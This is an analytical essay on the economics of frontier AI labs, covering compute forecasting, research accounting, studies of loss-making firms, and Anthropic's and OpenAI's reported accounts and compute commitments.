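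Labs that trail the frontier may have more room than they used to. Axios describes companies in "sticker shock" over their AI bills and quotes Altman calling their concern about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far." This is encouraging for a lab considering a retreat from the frontier but bad for one still paying to stay there, because customers who decide that a cheaper model will do stop paying the premium that covers training.

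The strongest objection to comparing training with rent is that research also makes models cheaper to run. If a lab spends $10 billion a year serving customers, a method that halves this cost adds $5 billion a year to gross profit, even if sales stay the same. The lab would still have that method if it stopped training, whereas last month's rent provides nothing once the month is over. Part of the research budget therefore buys something lasting. Labs could work out how large that part is from their own records, but outsiders can't. The lab may not keep the benefit for long, though, because once rivals find the same savings and cut their prices, most of the $5 billion goes to customers.

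## The view that a year's profit or loss says little either way

If some research has lasting value, a lab's yearly accounts are hard to interpret, because the lab records all its research spending as a cost in the year it spends the money. A lab also orders its computing a year or more before it knows how much customers will want, and a wrong guess can change its profit by more than any change in the underlying business. People who stress these points think a single year's profit or loss is weak evidence of how well a lab is doing.

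### Ordering computing before demand is known

Anthropic had told investors it would be profitable from 2028. In their February 2026 interview, Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic would not reinvest everything instead if it expected its technology to take off around then. Amodei replied that profit "happens when you underestimated the amount of demand" and that a loss comes from overestimating it.

According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said he spends more cautiously than the big cloud companies because it takes a year or two to build or reserve a data center. He said Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would rise from $10 billion a year at the beginning of 2026 to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If it grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach $250 billion, and a lab that had ordered for the faster path would have four times the computing it needed. Amodei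 assumed five-year terms, so ordering $1 trillion of computing a year would commit the lab to spending $5 trillion. He was fairly sure how fast the technology would improve but much less sure how soon customers would pay for it. He thought that might take one or two years, or possibly as many as five.

An example shows how much the guess matters. Suppose a lab buys $100 million of computing for next year and plans to use half for customers and half for research. At a 60% gross margin, the customers' half supports $125 million of revenue. The lab can't return any computing, so it uses whatever customers don't need for research, and cuts research if customers need more than planned. The table leaves out staff and other costs.

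| $ million | Demand as forecast | Demand halves | Demand 40% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for customers | 50 | 25 | 70 |
| Computing for research | 50 | 75 | 30 |
| Revenue | 125 | 62.5 | 175 |
| Total computing bill | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Profit or loss | +25 | −37.5 | +75 |

Because the computing bill is fixed, each dollar of revenue gained or lost changes profit by a dollar, and a 20% revenue shortfall would erase the profit. Forecasting errors of that size are easy to make when demand is growing fast. If the lab ordered computing two years ahead, expecting demand to triple each year, but demand grew 2.5 times a year, it would end up 31% below plan and the lab would lose about $13 million. If demand grew 3.5 times a year, the lab would make about $70 million.

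Amodei concluded that a lab has no single turning point after which it stays profitable. He told Patel that Anthropic might make a profit in 2026 if revenue grew fast enough. By June the company was telling investors to expect its first profitable quarter, with revenue more than doubling from the quarter before, according to R&D World. This fits his account, but improving margins would also have led to a better quarter.

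### What the forecasting argument leaves out

Amodei's summary oversimplifies his own model. The lab in the example makes a $25 million profit when its forecast is exactly right, and he told Patel that a lab with perfect forecasts would be profitable every year. So a lab can make a profit without having underestimated demand, but it loses money only if it overestimated demand, by more than 20% in this example.

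Even that holds only once growth has slowed. A lab that triples its computing every year can need a gross margin of 75% to break even, so with a 60% margin it would lose money even if it forecast demand perfectly. Amodei said his figures described where the industry was heading "in a year or two", so the argument can't explain most of the losses labs reported before then.

Investors also learn something important about a lab's customers when demand comes in at half the forecast. The lab gets 50% more research done that year, but Amodei's argument about diminishing returns implies that the extra research is worth less than it costs, which is why the lab hadn't planned to do it. Outsiders can't tell useful research from computing that the lab failed to sell.

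Profit also depends on how managers respond to a surge in demand. Suppose the lab in the example refuses to cut research when demand rises by 40%, and instead rents the extra computing it needs at short notice, paying double the usual price of $20 million. Its total costs are then $140 million and its profit is $35 million, less than half of the $75 million it would have made by cutting research. Its customers and revenue are the same either way. An investor who saw only the two profits would probably prefer the lab that had cut its research by 40%.

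### When a lab has to count the cost of research

US companies must charge research and development as an expense when they incur it. According to a guide to the rules in the online library of the publisher O'Reilly, the future benefits of research are in most cases too uncertain for companies to list it as an asset. Companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect it to last, and KPMG's *Research and development* (2025) notes that they may do the same for some assets they buy for research. So a lab that spends $6 billion on researchers and rented chips reports the whole cost at once, while a cloud company that spends $6 billion on chips it expects to last five years reports $1.2 billion in the first year.

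No US accounting standard deals specifically with AI, so companies apply older ones, according to the accounting firm Crowe. A company developing generative AI software to sell must treat all the costs as research until the product reaches "technological feasibility", according to EisnerAmper, another accounting firm. Many software companies take that to mean a working version. The advisory firm Embark says they reach this point so late that they have already recorded most of the cost as an expense. Labs may have some room for judgment, because a company that sells access to a model on its own servers can fall under the rules for internal-use software, according to CBIZ. Those rules let a company record some later development costs as an asset.

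Suppose a model costs $6 billion to develop and earns $4 billion of gross profit in its first year on sale. If the lab could spread the cost over 24 months, it would record $3 billion as an expense that year and report a profit of $1 billion. Over 12 months, it would record all $6 billion and report a loss of $2 billion. Any period longer than 18 months, the time gross profit would take to cover the cost at that rate, gives a first-year profit. The last two columns of the table show two possible second years.

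| $ billion | Year of development | First year on sale | Second year, if it earns another 4 | Second year, if it earns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charged at once | −6 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Over 12 months | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| Over 24 months | 0 | +1 | +1 | −3 |

The lab makes $2 billion in total if the model sells for two years and loses $2 billion if it sells for one, whichever accounting method it uses. The method only changes when the lab reports the cost. Writing the cost off over 24 months assumes the model will sell for that long. If it sells for only one year, the lab reports a profit in the first year and a larger loss in the second. Charging the full cost immediately avoids that assumption, but the lab then reports its worst result in the year it finishes a new model.

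The choice of accounting method matters much less once spending stops growing. A lab that spends $6 billion a year on research charges $6 billion a year if it counts the cost at once. With a two-year write-off, it charges half the cost of each of its last two models, which is also $6 billion. But if research spending triples every year, the immediate charge is 4.5 times the charge under a two-year write-off that starts when the model goes on sale. The accounting argument is therefore another version of Amodei's claim that losses come from growth, and it does not explain why a lab still loses money after its research costs have levelled off.

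### What studies of ordinary companies found

Losses are now common among companies that are not expected to fail. Gu and Lev report in *When A Loss Isn't Really A Loss* that 46% of US public companies had an annual loss in 2019, as did 70% of those in high technology and science. Accounting researchers have studied what investors learn from these losses for three decades, usually by measuring how closely share prices follow them.

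This view began with Hayn's *The information content of losses* (1995), which used US data from 1962 to 1990 to estimate how strongly share returns moved with companies' earnings, a measure called the earnings response coefficient. Share prices responded less to losses than to profits, and losses explained less of the variation in returns. Hayn argued that shareholders don't expect losses to go on forever because they can close or sell a business that keeps losing money. If a company's assets would fetch $50 million and its owners are about to sell, it is worth about $50 million whether it lost $5 million or $10 million last year.

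Later research supported the idea that owners and managers act on losses. Lawrence, Sloan and Sun (2014) attribute the short life of losses to companies cutting back their operations, citing the electronics chain RadioShack, which planned to close up to 1,100 stores as its quarterly loss widened. But Li (2012), in *Separating Information About Cash Flows From Information About Risk in Losses*, argued that a loss can be informative even when the share price responds weakly to it. Li examined 127,656 yearly company results from 1962 to 2010, 21% of them losses, and split share price movements into news about future cash and news about risk. Losses were bad news about cash but good news about risk, because owners who may sell a business will know sooner what they will get for it. The two effects largely cancelled out in the share price.

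Several losses in a row are more worrying than one. Joos and Plesko (*Valuing Loss Firms*, 2004) counted how often US companies returned to profit, using results from 1971 to 2000. After a first loss, 45% were profitable the next year, compared with 35% after two consecutive losses and 28% after five. They also found that research made up a growing part of the losses least likely to reverse, and that investors rewarded companies that spent more on it. A long run of losses had therefore become a weaker sign that the owners would give up.

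Gu, Lev and Zhu (2023), in *All losses are not alike*, tried to separate losses caused by accounting rules from other losses. They recalculated each company's earnings as if it had spread its spending on research and other intangible investments over several years. They used the term "GAAP losers", after the US accounting rules, for companies that had reported a loss but made a profit on this basis, and "real losers" for those that lost money on both measures. Manne (2023), writing for the University at Buffalo, where Gu works, describes the sample as 172,000 firms from 1980 to 2018, which makes sense only if each company is counted once per year. The adjusted earnings of GAAP losers were as informative to investors as those of profitable companies. GAAP losers also performed better in later years than other companies.

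Marton and Starica, in *Accounting for Investments in Intangible Assets*, dispute the finding about informativeness. Gu and colleagues compared how strongly share prices responded to earnings, which was 0.314 for GAAP losers and 0.268 for profitable companies. But share prices can respond strongly to each dollar of earnings even when earnings explain little of the variation in returns. By the usual measure of explanatory power, adjusted earnings accounted for 6.9% of that variation among GAAP losers, 8% among real losers and 15.3% among profitable companies. The adjustment therefore did not make GAAP losers' earnings as informative as those of profitable companies. This criticism is convincing, but it does not affect the result about later performance. Even among profitable companies, earnings explained less than a sixth of the variation in returns.

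Marton and Starica then ran their own test on 87,165 yearly results from 10,601 US companies between 1988 and 2023. They had a machine-learning program estimate each company's market value from one measure of earnings at a time, along with its industry, debt and other characteristics, and compared the errors. The bottom line gave the least accurate estimates. Sales, gross profit and operating earnings before any investment spending gave the most accurate ones for companies with losses, whether research spending or weak operations had caused the loss. Removing research from costs improved the estimates, but writing it off gradually made them worse again. Across all companies, the best measure was only about 3% more accurate than the bottom line.

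### Whether these results apply to AI labs

Nobody can yet run the same tests on the labs, because Anthropic's shares have traded only since November 2026. The studies' main conclusion is that sales and gross profit are a better guide for investors in a loss-making company than its net loss. That probably applies to the labs too, since it held for companies with very different assets and for losses with different causes.

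Hayn's explanation fits the labs less well. RadioShack could close stores and keep the rest of the chain, but a lab that stops developing models soon loses customers, and it may still have to pay for computing it ordered years ahead. Its owners would get much less by walking away than the owners of a company that can shrink. A lab's loss may therefore be more serious than the same loss at such a company.

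The adjustment that Gu and colleagues favour also depends on how long research keeps its value. In adjusting the accounts of the software company DocuSign this way, Gu and Lev wrote off its research at 30% a year, on the assumption that software lasts three to five years. At that rate, the lab would write off $1.8 billion of its $6 billion model in the first year on sale and report a profit of $2.2 billion, whereas writing the model off over 12 months would give it a $2 billion loss. Armstrong's estimate that a frontier model has a half-life of six months supports the shorter period. The methods that a lab learns while developing a model may last longer, but its rivals can learn them too.

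### Keeping the argument from excusing every loss

One objection is that a lab could use these arguments to explain away any result. It can blame a loss on the forecast or the accounting rules, and it can always choose a write-off period long enough to turn the loss into a profit. Executives at failing companies have made similar excuses. Lee (2026), in *How to think about AI company finances*, gives the example of MoviePass, which sold cinema subscriptions for $9.95 a month. Its chief executive defended its losses in 2018 by pointing to Amazon's. In the first half of that year, MoviePass took $121 million from subscribers and paid $313 million for their tickets, a gross margin of −159%. Neither better forecasting nor different accounting would have helped, because the company lost money on the service itself.

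Investors can check the forecasting argument, because honest errors should go in both directions. If demand for the lab in the example is 20% above forecast one year and 20% below it the next, the lab makes $50 million and then nothing, and the average is the $25 million it would have made with perfect forecasts. A lab that blames its forecasts for losses year after year either orders too much every time or has a business that doesn't cover its costs. Averaging works less well while a lab is growing quickly, because the latest year is much larger than the others, but investors could still compare each year's demand with the lab's forecast.

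Investors can start with gross margin, which is 60% in all three columns of the forecasting example because it reflects what the lab earns on each sale, not how well it predicted the number of sales. They would also want to know the lab's research spending. From the split of computing between customers and research, and the price of any capacity rented at short notice, they could tell whether a good year set back the next model. Over a longer period, they could compare what each model earned with what it cost.

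Accounting treatment affects cash flow less than profit. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026 to its rising share price, which raised the value of notes it had issued. He puts its cash flow for the same period at a positive $3.9 billion. Companies' adjusted figures can also help. Leung and Veenman (2018), in *Non-GAAP Earnings Disclosure in Loss Firms*, found that by leaving certain costs out of these figures, loss-making companies make up for the low informativeness of the official loss. Investors still have to check which costs a lab has left out, especially whether they include training.

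A lab's survival depends most on how far demand could fall below its forecast before the lab failed to cover its computing bill. Amodei described margins as the buffer between buying too much computing and buying too little. The lab in the example, which planned to use half its computing for research, could absorb a 20% shortfall. With a gross margin of 80% it could absorb 60%, and with a margin of 50% it would lose money as soon as demand fell below the forecast.

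## What Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts show

The labs discussed so far were invented, but Anthropic's prospectus gives figures for a real one. A US company has to publish a prospectus before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and amended it with newer figures on November 2 and November 10. Until then, outsiders had relied on leaks and projections, which could be far off. Epoch AI had estimated Anthropic's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion, but the actual figure was $12.65 billion. OpenAI has not published a prospectus. Its figures come from audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 that Zitron obtained, and from investor documents that journalists saw.

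### Anthropic's revenue and costs

The 2024 and 2025 figures below come from Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026), which summarized Reuters' reporting on a draft of the prospectus. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The third-quarter figures come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), except for the computing bill, which 钛媒体 reported. "Everything else" is what remains after subtraction.

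| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.4 | 4.6 | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | −2.4 | −7.3 | −8.9 | −9.9 |
| Everything else | −1.0 | −5.3 | −8.0 | −7.6 |
| Operating loss | −3.0 | −8.1 | −0.7 | −0.6 |

In 2025 Anthropic spent $1.60 on computing alone for every dollar of revenue. The quarterly figure fell from $2.51 in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026 (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Anthropic made its first operating profit that quarter, $974 million, but it had lost about $1.7 billion in the quarter before, so it lost $693 million over the half-year.

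The discount from SpaceX could account for that whole profit. At the full fee, May and June would have cost $2.5 billion, so a discount of 39% or more would be worth at least $974 million. But SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), shows that the capacity was still coming online in those months, so it's unclear how much of the discount was a lower price for the same capacity and how much reflected less capacity.

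### How the computing divides between customers and research

Anthropic's cost of revenue, which is mainly the computing used to answer paying customers, was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Its total computing bill was $8.9 billion, so paying customers accounted for at most about 27% of it. The other $6.5 billion or more, at least about 73%, went to research and other uses. Some of that may have gone to answering people who use Claude for free, since companies can count such use as marketing.

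Kahn also reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development. That can't be right, because it is more than the company's entire computing bill. The $9.7 billion probably covers all research and development spending, in which case about $3.2 billion of it went to researchers and other costs besides computing.

Anthropic's cost of revenue was $2.4 billion on sales of $16.3 billion, a gross margin of 85%, the figure in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Kahn writes that the cost of revenue had risen 135% in a year, so it must have been about $1 billion in the first half of 2025. Sales were about $1.2 billion in that period, for a gross margin of roughly 12%. Sales grew fourteenfold while the cost of serving customers little more than doubled. Cheaper inference must explain a good part of that, along with customers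 who pay by usage and buy the more expensive models, but the totals don't show how much each contributed.

Anthropic's research share of about 73% was below its gross margin of 85%, so it passed Amodei's break-even test. Revenue exceeded computing costs by $7.3 billion, but staff, partners' commissions, marketing and other costs came to $8.0 billion, leaving a small loss. Revenue could have fallen 45% and still covered the half-year's computing bill, but nothing would have been left for the other costs.

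### Why the net loss was $80.7 billion

Few companies have ever reported a net loss as large as Anthropic's in the first half of 2026. The loss came from convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares, and almost none of it was money spent.

Suppose an investor lends a start-up worth $10 billion $100 million through a note that converts into 1% of the company. A year later the company is worth $30 billion, so the right to 1% of it is worth $300 million. If the start-up carries the note in its accounts at market value, it has to report the $200 million increase in its debt as a loss, even though no cash has changed hands. When the note converts, the investor receives shares and the debt disappears. The other shareholders then own a slightly smaller part of a company that is worth three times as much.

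According to Parekh, Anthropic lost $72.4 billion in the half-year on changes in the value of such notes and similar instruments, and another $8.8 billion on agreements to issue more of them. Without these losses it would have reported a net profit of around $0.5 billion, presumably because interest on its cash outweighed the operating loss. About $34 billion of the $42 billion net loss in 2025 had the same cause, as did most of the $23.3 billion that Anthropic lost in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

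This kind of loss grows when investors become more enthusiastic. It should mostly disappear once the notes have turned into shares, and Mowshowitz argues that they effectively already had.

### Four results for the same half-year

| First half of 2026 | $ billion | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Net result | −80.7 | What was left for shareholders after everything, including paper changes in value? |
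| Operating result | −0.7 | Did customers pay for all the costs of the period, research and pay in shares included? |
| Adjusted operating result | +1.6 | Did they pay for those costs apart from pay in shares and charitable charges? |
| Cash flow from operations | +3.9 | Did running the business bring in money or use it up? |

The operating result is the most useful of the four measures for judging the business. It is also the strictest of those that exclude the notes, because Anthropic expenses all of its research spending immediately.

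The adjusted figure is $2.3 billion better, mostly because it excludes pay in shares. Paying employees in shares dilutes the other owners' stakes, and a lab that stopped doing so would have to pay higher salaries. But the adjusted figure is more useful for comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, because OpenAI's recent quarterly results are public only in that form.

Cash flow from operations leaves out equipment purchases and other investments, but the change in the cash balance gives a rough idea of their size. Anthropic held $20.3 billion at the end of 2025. Over the next six months it raised $110.8 billion and took in $3.9 billion from operations, which would have brought its balance to $135.0 billion. It held $131.7 billion at the end of June, so about $3.3 billion went to other uses. After those payments, the business roughly broke even in cash. In the first half of 2025, operations alone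 used $1.5 billion.

### The third quarter

The first amendment to the prospectus put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion, slightly above the $16.8 billion in press reports. That was 47% more than in the second quarter, when growth had been much faster. The operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the loss, which Rijo quotes from the amendment: a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for a programme that matches employees' donations, and the $5.0 billion of short-term computing. Either alone could explain the loss. If short-term capacity costs just 13% more than the same capacity under a multi-year contract, the extra cost is about $570 million, the size of the whole loss, and Anthropic described the price difference as significant. Anthropic is in the position of the lab in the forecasting example, which rents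 computing at short notice because it would rather not cut research.

Excluding stock-based pay and the donation charge, Anthropic earned about $2.5 billion, slightly more than in the second quarter, but its adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%. The change between quarters is more worrying than either margin. Adjusted costs rose by about $5.1 billion while revenue rose by $5.4 billion, so each additional dollar of sales brought about 94 cents of additional cost.

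Cheaper long-term computing should reverse some of that, but prices may not recover. Nolan reports that price reductions on new model versions and contract discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52%.

### OpenAI's accounts

Zitron published the main figures from OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, after the Financial Times verified the documents. OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, and its operating loss rose from $8.78 billion to $20.92 billion.

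The "nearly 8X" in the title compares net losses of $5.09 billion and $38.53 billion. Most of the increase comes from the same source as Anthropic's paper loss. OpenAI changed from a non-profit to a for-profit structure in 2025 and recorded a $41.55 billion loss on the changing value of convertible interests and warrants, which are rights to buy or receive shares. This brought the group's total net loss to $60.35 billion. Group accounts normally assign part of a loss to outside investors who own stakes in subsidiaries, and the labels in OpenAI's accounts indicate that the $38.53 billion is the parent company's part. Zitron writes that OpenAI reached the lower figure by removing costs, but it hadn't removed any.

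OpenAI's operating loss grew 2.4-fold in 2025 while its revenue grew 3.5-fold, so it lost less per dollar of revenue than the year before. The next table shows both companies' costs in cents per dollar of revenue.

| Cents per dollar of revenue | OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | 72 | 57 | 15 |
| Research and development | 211 | 147 | 60 |
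| Sales, marketing and administration | 55 | 56 | 30 |
| Operating loss | 237 | 160 | 4 |

Anthropic looks far better in the table, but the columns cover different periods. In 2025 Anthropic lost $1.76 for every dollar of revenue, worse than OpenAI's $1.60. The two companies' results diverged only in 2026, mostly because Anthropic's revenue grew much faster.

OpenAI also split its computing differently. In 2025 it paid Microsoft, its main supplier and a large shareholder, $17.2 billion, about half of all its costs. Of this, $10.6 billion was for research and development and $6.0 billion was for serving customers. Research took about 62% of the Microsoft bill, compared with Anthropic's share of about 73% a few months later. OpenAI bought computing from other companies too, so its overall split may be different.

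The newest figures come from investor documents that the Wall Street Journal saw. OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third, while its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The adjusted losses exclude pay in shares, which was $2.6 billion in the third quarter according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which also cites the Journal. Including it brings the third-quarter operating loss to at least $13.5 billion, nearly two thirds of the loss for all of 2025.

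OpenAI's adjusted margin improved from −150% to −109%. The improvement came from sales growth, since costs still rose by about $4.1 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion, or $1.24 of new cost for each new dollar of sales. A company whose costs and sales keep growing at that ratio can improve its margin every quarter and never reach a profit. To become profitable, OpenAI has to add less than a dollar of cost for each new dollar of sales. Its investors may expect that to happen because some of the new cost is research that could pay off later, and because OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen to roughly $50 billion by the end of September.

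Comparing the two companies' revenue directly overstates Anthropic's lead. Dina notes that Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through its cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales. The accounting difference also affects the margins, but no plausible correction would close the gap between 15% and −109%.

### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Published totals for Anthropic's future computing bill differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, partly because of new contracts but mostly because writers counted different things.

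In early September 2026, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) could count only the deals Anthropic had announced, which totaled a little over $180 billion. The draft prospectus that Reuters saw later that month listed at least $518 billion in spending with six partners over about ten years. When the public version appeared, Kahn counted $475 billion of cloud computing and up to $750 billion including leased chips. A second Fortune article on the same day, Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), gave a different total, and Parekh and Mowshowitz both got roughly $800 billion.

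The two amendments have the most complete figures. On November 2, Anthropic put its total purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, including contracts signed after the end of September. On November 10, it raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Nearly all of the total is for computing and related infrastructure.

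| When published | Total, $ billion | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| September 6 | over 180 | Deals that Anthropic had announced |
| September 29 | 518 | Expected spending with six partners over about ten years |
| October 26 | 475 | Cloud computing only |
| October 26 | up to 750 | Cloud computing and leased chips |
| November 2 | 895.4 | All purchase commitments and leases, including some signed in October |
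| November 10 | 900.9 | The same, updated |

Anthropic would have to pay about 80% of the $518 billion in the draft even if its customers left, because it either could not cancel those commitments or had to pay them regardless of usage. The four largest items in Dina's account that look binding are Google at $111.1 billion, Amazon at $110 billion, Microsoft at $31.4 billion and $161.2 billion of equipment leases tied to the chip company Broadcom. They total $413.7 billion, almost exactly 80%, so they are probably the binding part. The Google agreement works like a minimum spend. If Anthropic uses less than it promised, it "must pay Google the difference."

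Since then the cloud contracts have grown. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that, as of the first amendment to the filing, Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their services. With the Broadcom leases, its firm commitments come to at least $437 billion, a little under half of the latest total.

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX, whose AI business was formerly a separate company, xAI, are at the other extreme. Dina values them at up to $84.5 billion through 2029, but either side can end the $1.25 billion-a-month agreement with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion of it at a time. If computing is scarce, SpaceX ending the agreement could hurt Anthropic more than paying the fee would.

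These commitments differ from ordinary debt because, as Sean points out, Anthropic pays only as suppliers deliver the capacity, so if a data center opens a year late, the bill also comes a year late. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The other $449 billion is spread over 2031 to 2045, averaging $30 billion a year. That is less than Anthropic spends now because existing contracts run out, and the company will need to sign new ones if it is still in business.

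Anthropic's customers have committed to little future spending. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and most can reduce their use or leave at short notice. Kahn puts the unused portion of signed customer contracts at about $10.8 billion in June, or 15% of Anthropic's computing bill for the next twelve months. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025, so losing either one could be expensive.

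So far existing customers have increased their spending. Rolfes had estimated Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140%, but the company reports about 900%, according to Rijo, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. The increase mostly reflects how quickly businesses adopted coding agents, which is a one-time change.

### Suppliers who are also shareholders

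Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that the offering raised $93.5 billion at $83 a share, with $91.6 billion going to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. The company would have received about $79 billion if the banks had not used their option to buy another 147 million shares. According to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026), the shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion.

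In a separate sale at the same price, seven companies bought $26.0 billion of non-voting shares: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All seven make chips or chip parts, or rent chips out. Amazon was already an investor, and Cape Fear Advisors finds $8.0 billion of convertible notes in its accounts, an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more, and a credit facility that becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity.

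Critics worry that suppliers in such arrangements are funding their own sales. For example, a supplier might invest $10 billion in a lab, which spends it on the supplier's chips, and the supplier would report $10 billion of sales. Investors who valued the supplier as though independent customers had bought the chips would overestimate demand.

Circular funding is small compared with Anthropic's orders. The $26.0 billion is less than 3% of the $900.9 billion, and Amazon's notes and option equal about 12% of what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. Most of the money has to come from customers or from investors who aren't suppliers. The ties with suppliers matter more if Anthropic runs into trouble, because a supplier would lose an important customer and the value of its stake at the same time. Some suppliers have also borrowed to fill Anthropic's orders. Broadcom sought $60 billion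 of debt to pay for its chips, so part of the risk has passed to lenders who may not own any Anthropic shares.

People who buy Anthropic's shares on the market get little say in how much the company spends. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one special share held by the founders carries 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company chooses most of the board.

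### What revenue would cover the bill

Anthropic's commitments through 2030 can be used to estimate how much it has to grow. If the $451.6 billion total includes the first year's $70.7 billion, $380.9 billion remains for the 39 months from October 2027 to December 2030, an average of $117 billion a year. This assumes that Anthropic pays every commitment on schedule and buys no other computing. The revenue it needs then depends on what share of that revenue it can spend on computing. Anthropic spent 48% in the profitable second quarter of 2026 and 58% in the third.

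| Share of revenue spent on computing | Revenue needed, October 2026 to September 2027 | Average yearly revenue needed after that, to the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $177 billion | $293 billion |
| 50% | $141 billion | $234 billion |
| 60% | $118 billion | $195 billion |
| 75% | $94 billion | $156 billion |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. To reach the $118 billion in the 60% row, the company would have to grow by about 23% in each of the next four quarters. The 50% row would require about 32% a quarter. Neither rate seems far-fetched for a company that grew 47% in the third quarter. The later years are less certain because they require around $200 billion a year in revenue for more than three years, and Anthropic expects growth to slow. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, also concludes that annual revenue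 has to reach the hundreds of billions, and says demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, may be close to saturation.

Anthropic has large reserves if that happens. It had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including an unused credit line, and the November share sales added $117.6 billion before fees, for a total of about $264 billion.

If revenue stopped growing and stayed at $68 billion a year, and costs other than computing stayed at their third-quarter level, excluding the donation charge, those costs would take about $22 billion a year and leave $45 billion for computing. By the end of 2030, that would cover about $193 billion of the $452 billion bill. The remaining $259 billion almost exactly equals the cushion. Anthropic could therefore survive four years without growth, but it would end them with its cushion used up and 15 more years of commitments.

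If Anthropic's revenue fell by half and stayed there, its money would run out in the second half of 2029. Amodei told the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its computing around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which he thinks it has about a 90% chance of beating. A lasting fall in revenue would be much worse than that scenario. Anthropic could delay running out of money, for example by cutting staff, ending the SpaceX contract or reselling capacity to other companies. Reselling would help least if the whole industry were short of customers.

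## Whether a model earns back its cost before rivals overtake it

The first point on which Amodei and Zitron disagree is whether a model brings in more gross profit than it cost to develop before a better one displaces it (m above 1 in the payback rule). Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish profits for individual models, so their accounts can't settle this. Outsiders have studied GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, more closely on this question than any other frontier model.

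### What GPT-5 earned and cost

Epoch AI published its study in January 2026. In March, after hearing from people familiar with OpenAI's finances, it raised its estimate of inference costs and lowered its estimate of marketing costs. Figures existed only for the whole company, so Epoch estimated the results of a "bundle", meaning everything OpenAI sold while GPT-5 was its flagship, from August 7, 2025 until GPT-5.2 came out on December 11. The bundle includes ChatGPT subscriptions, developer access and older models such as GPT-4o.

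OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and had reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. If it grew steadily between those points, it averaged about $1.5 billion a month, or $6 billion for the period. To estimate inference costs, Epoch started from a reported gross margin of 33% for 2025. On $13.1 billion of revenue, that implies about $8.8 billion spent on running models. Epoch assigned the bundle a share of that spending in proportion to its revenue.

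| GPT-5 bundle, August to December 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6 |
| Inference, for paying and free users | −4 |
| Gross profit | 2 |
| Staff who run and sell the products | −1 |
| Sales and marketing | −0.5 |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | −0.2 |
| Result before research | about 0 |

Before research costs, the margin is about −5%, with a plausible range of −30% to +10%. OpenAI also owed Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly around 20%, which would have cost it another $1.2 billion.

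Development costs were harder to estimate. Epoch put OpenAI's research and development spending for 2025 at $15 billion: $8.3 billion for computing, $4.6 billion for staff, $1 billion for data and the rest for offices and other equipment. It assumed that work on GPT-5 began when OpenAI released its previous flagship, o3, on April 16. Since spending was growing quickly, about 35% of the year's total, or a little over $5 billion, fell between that date and GPT-5's launch. The bundle earned $2 billion against that cost, so m was about 0.4.

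Several of these inputs are guesses. Epoch assumed that 40% of staff pay went to running the products and 60% to research, because OpenAI's computing was split that way. It estimated marketing by scaling up an old figure. Neither guess affects gross profit, which Epoch thought could have been anywhere from 25% to 45% of revenue, or at most $2.7 billion.

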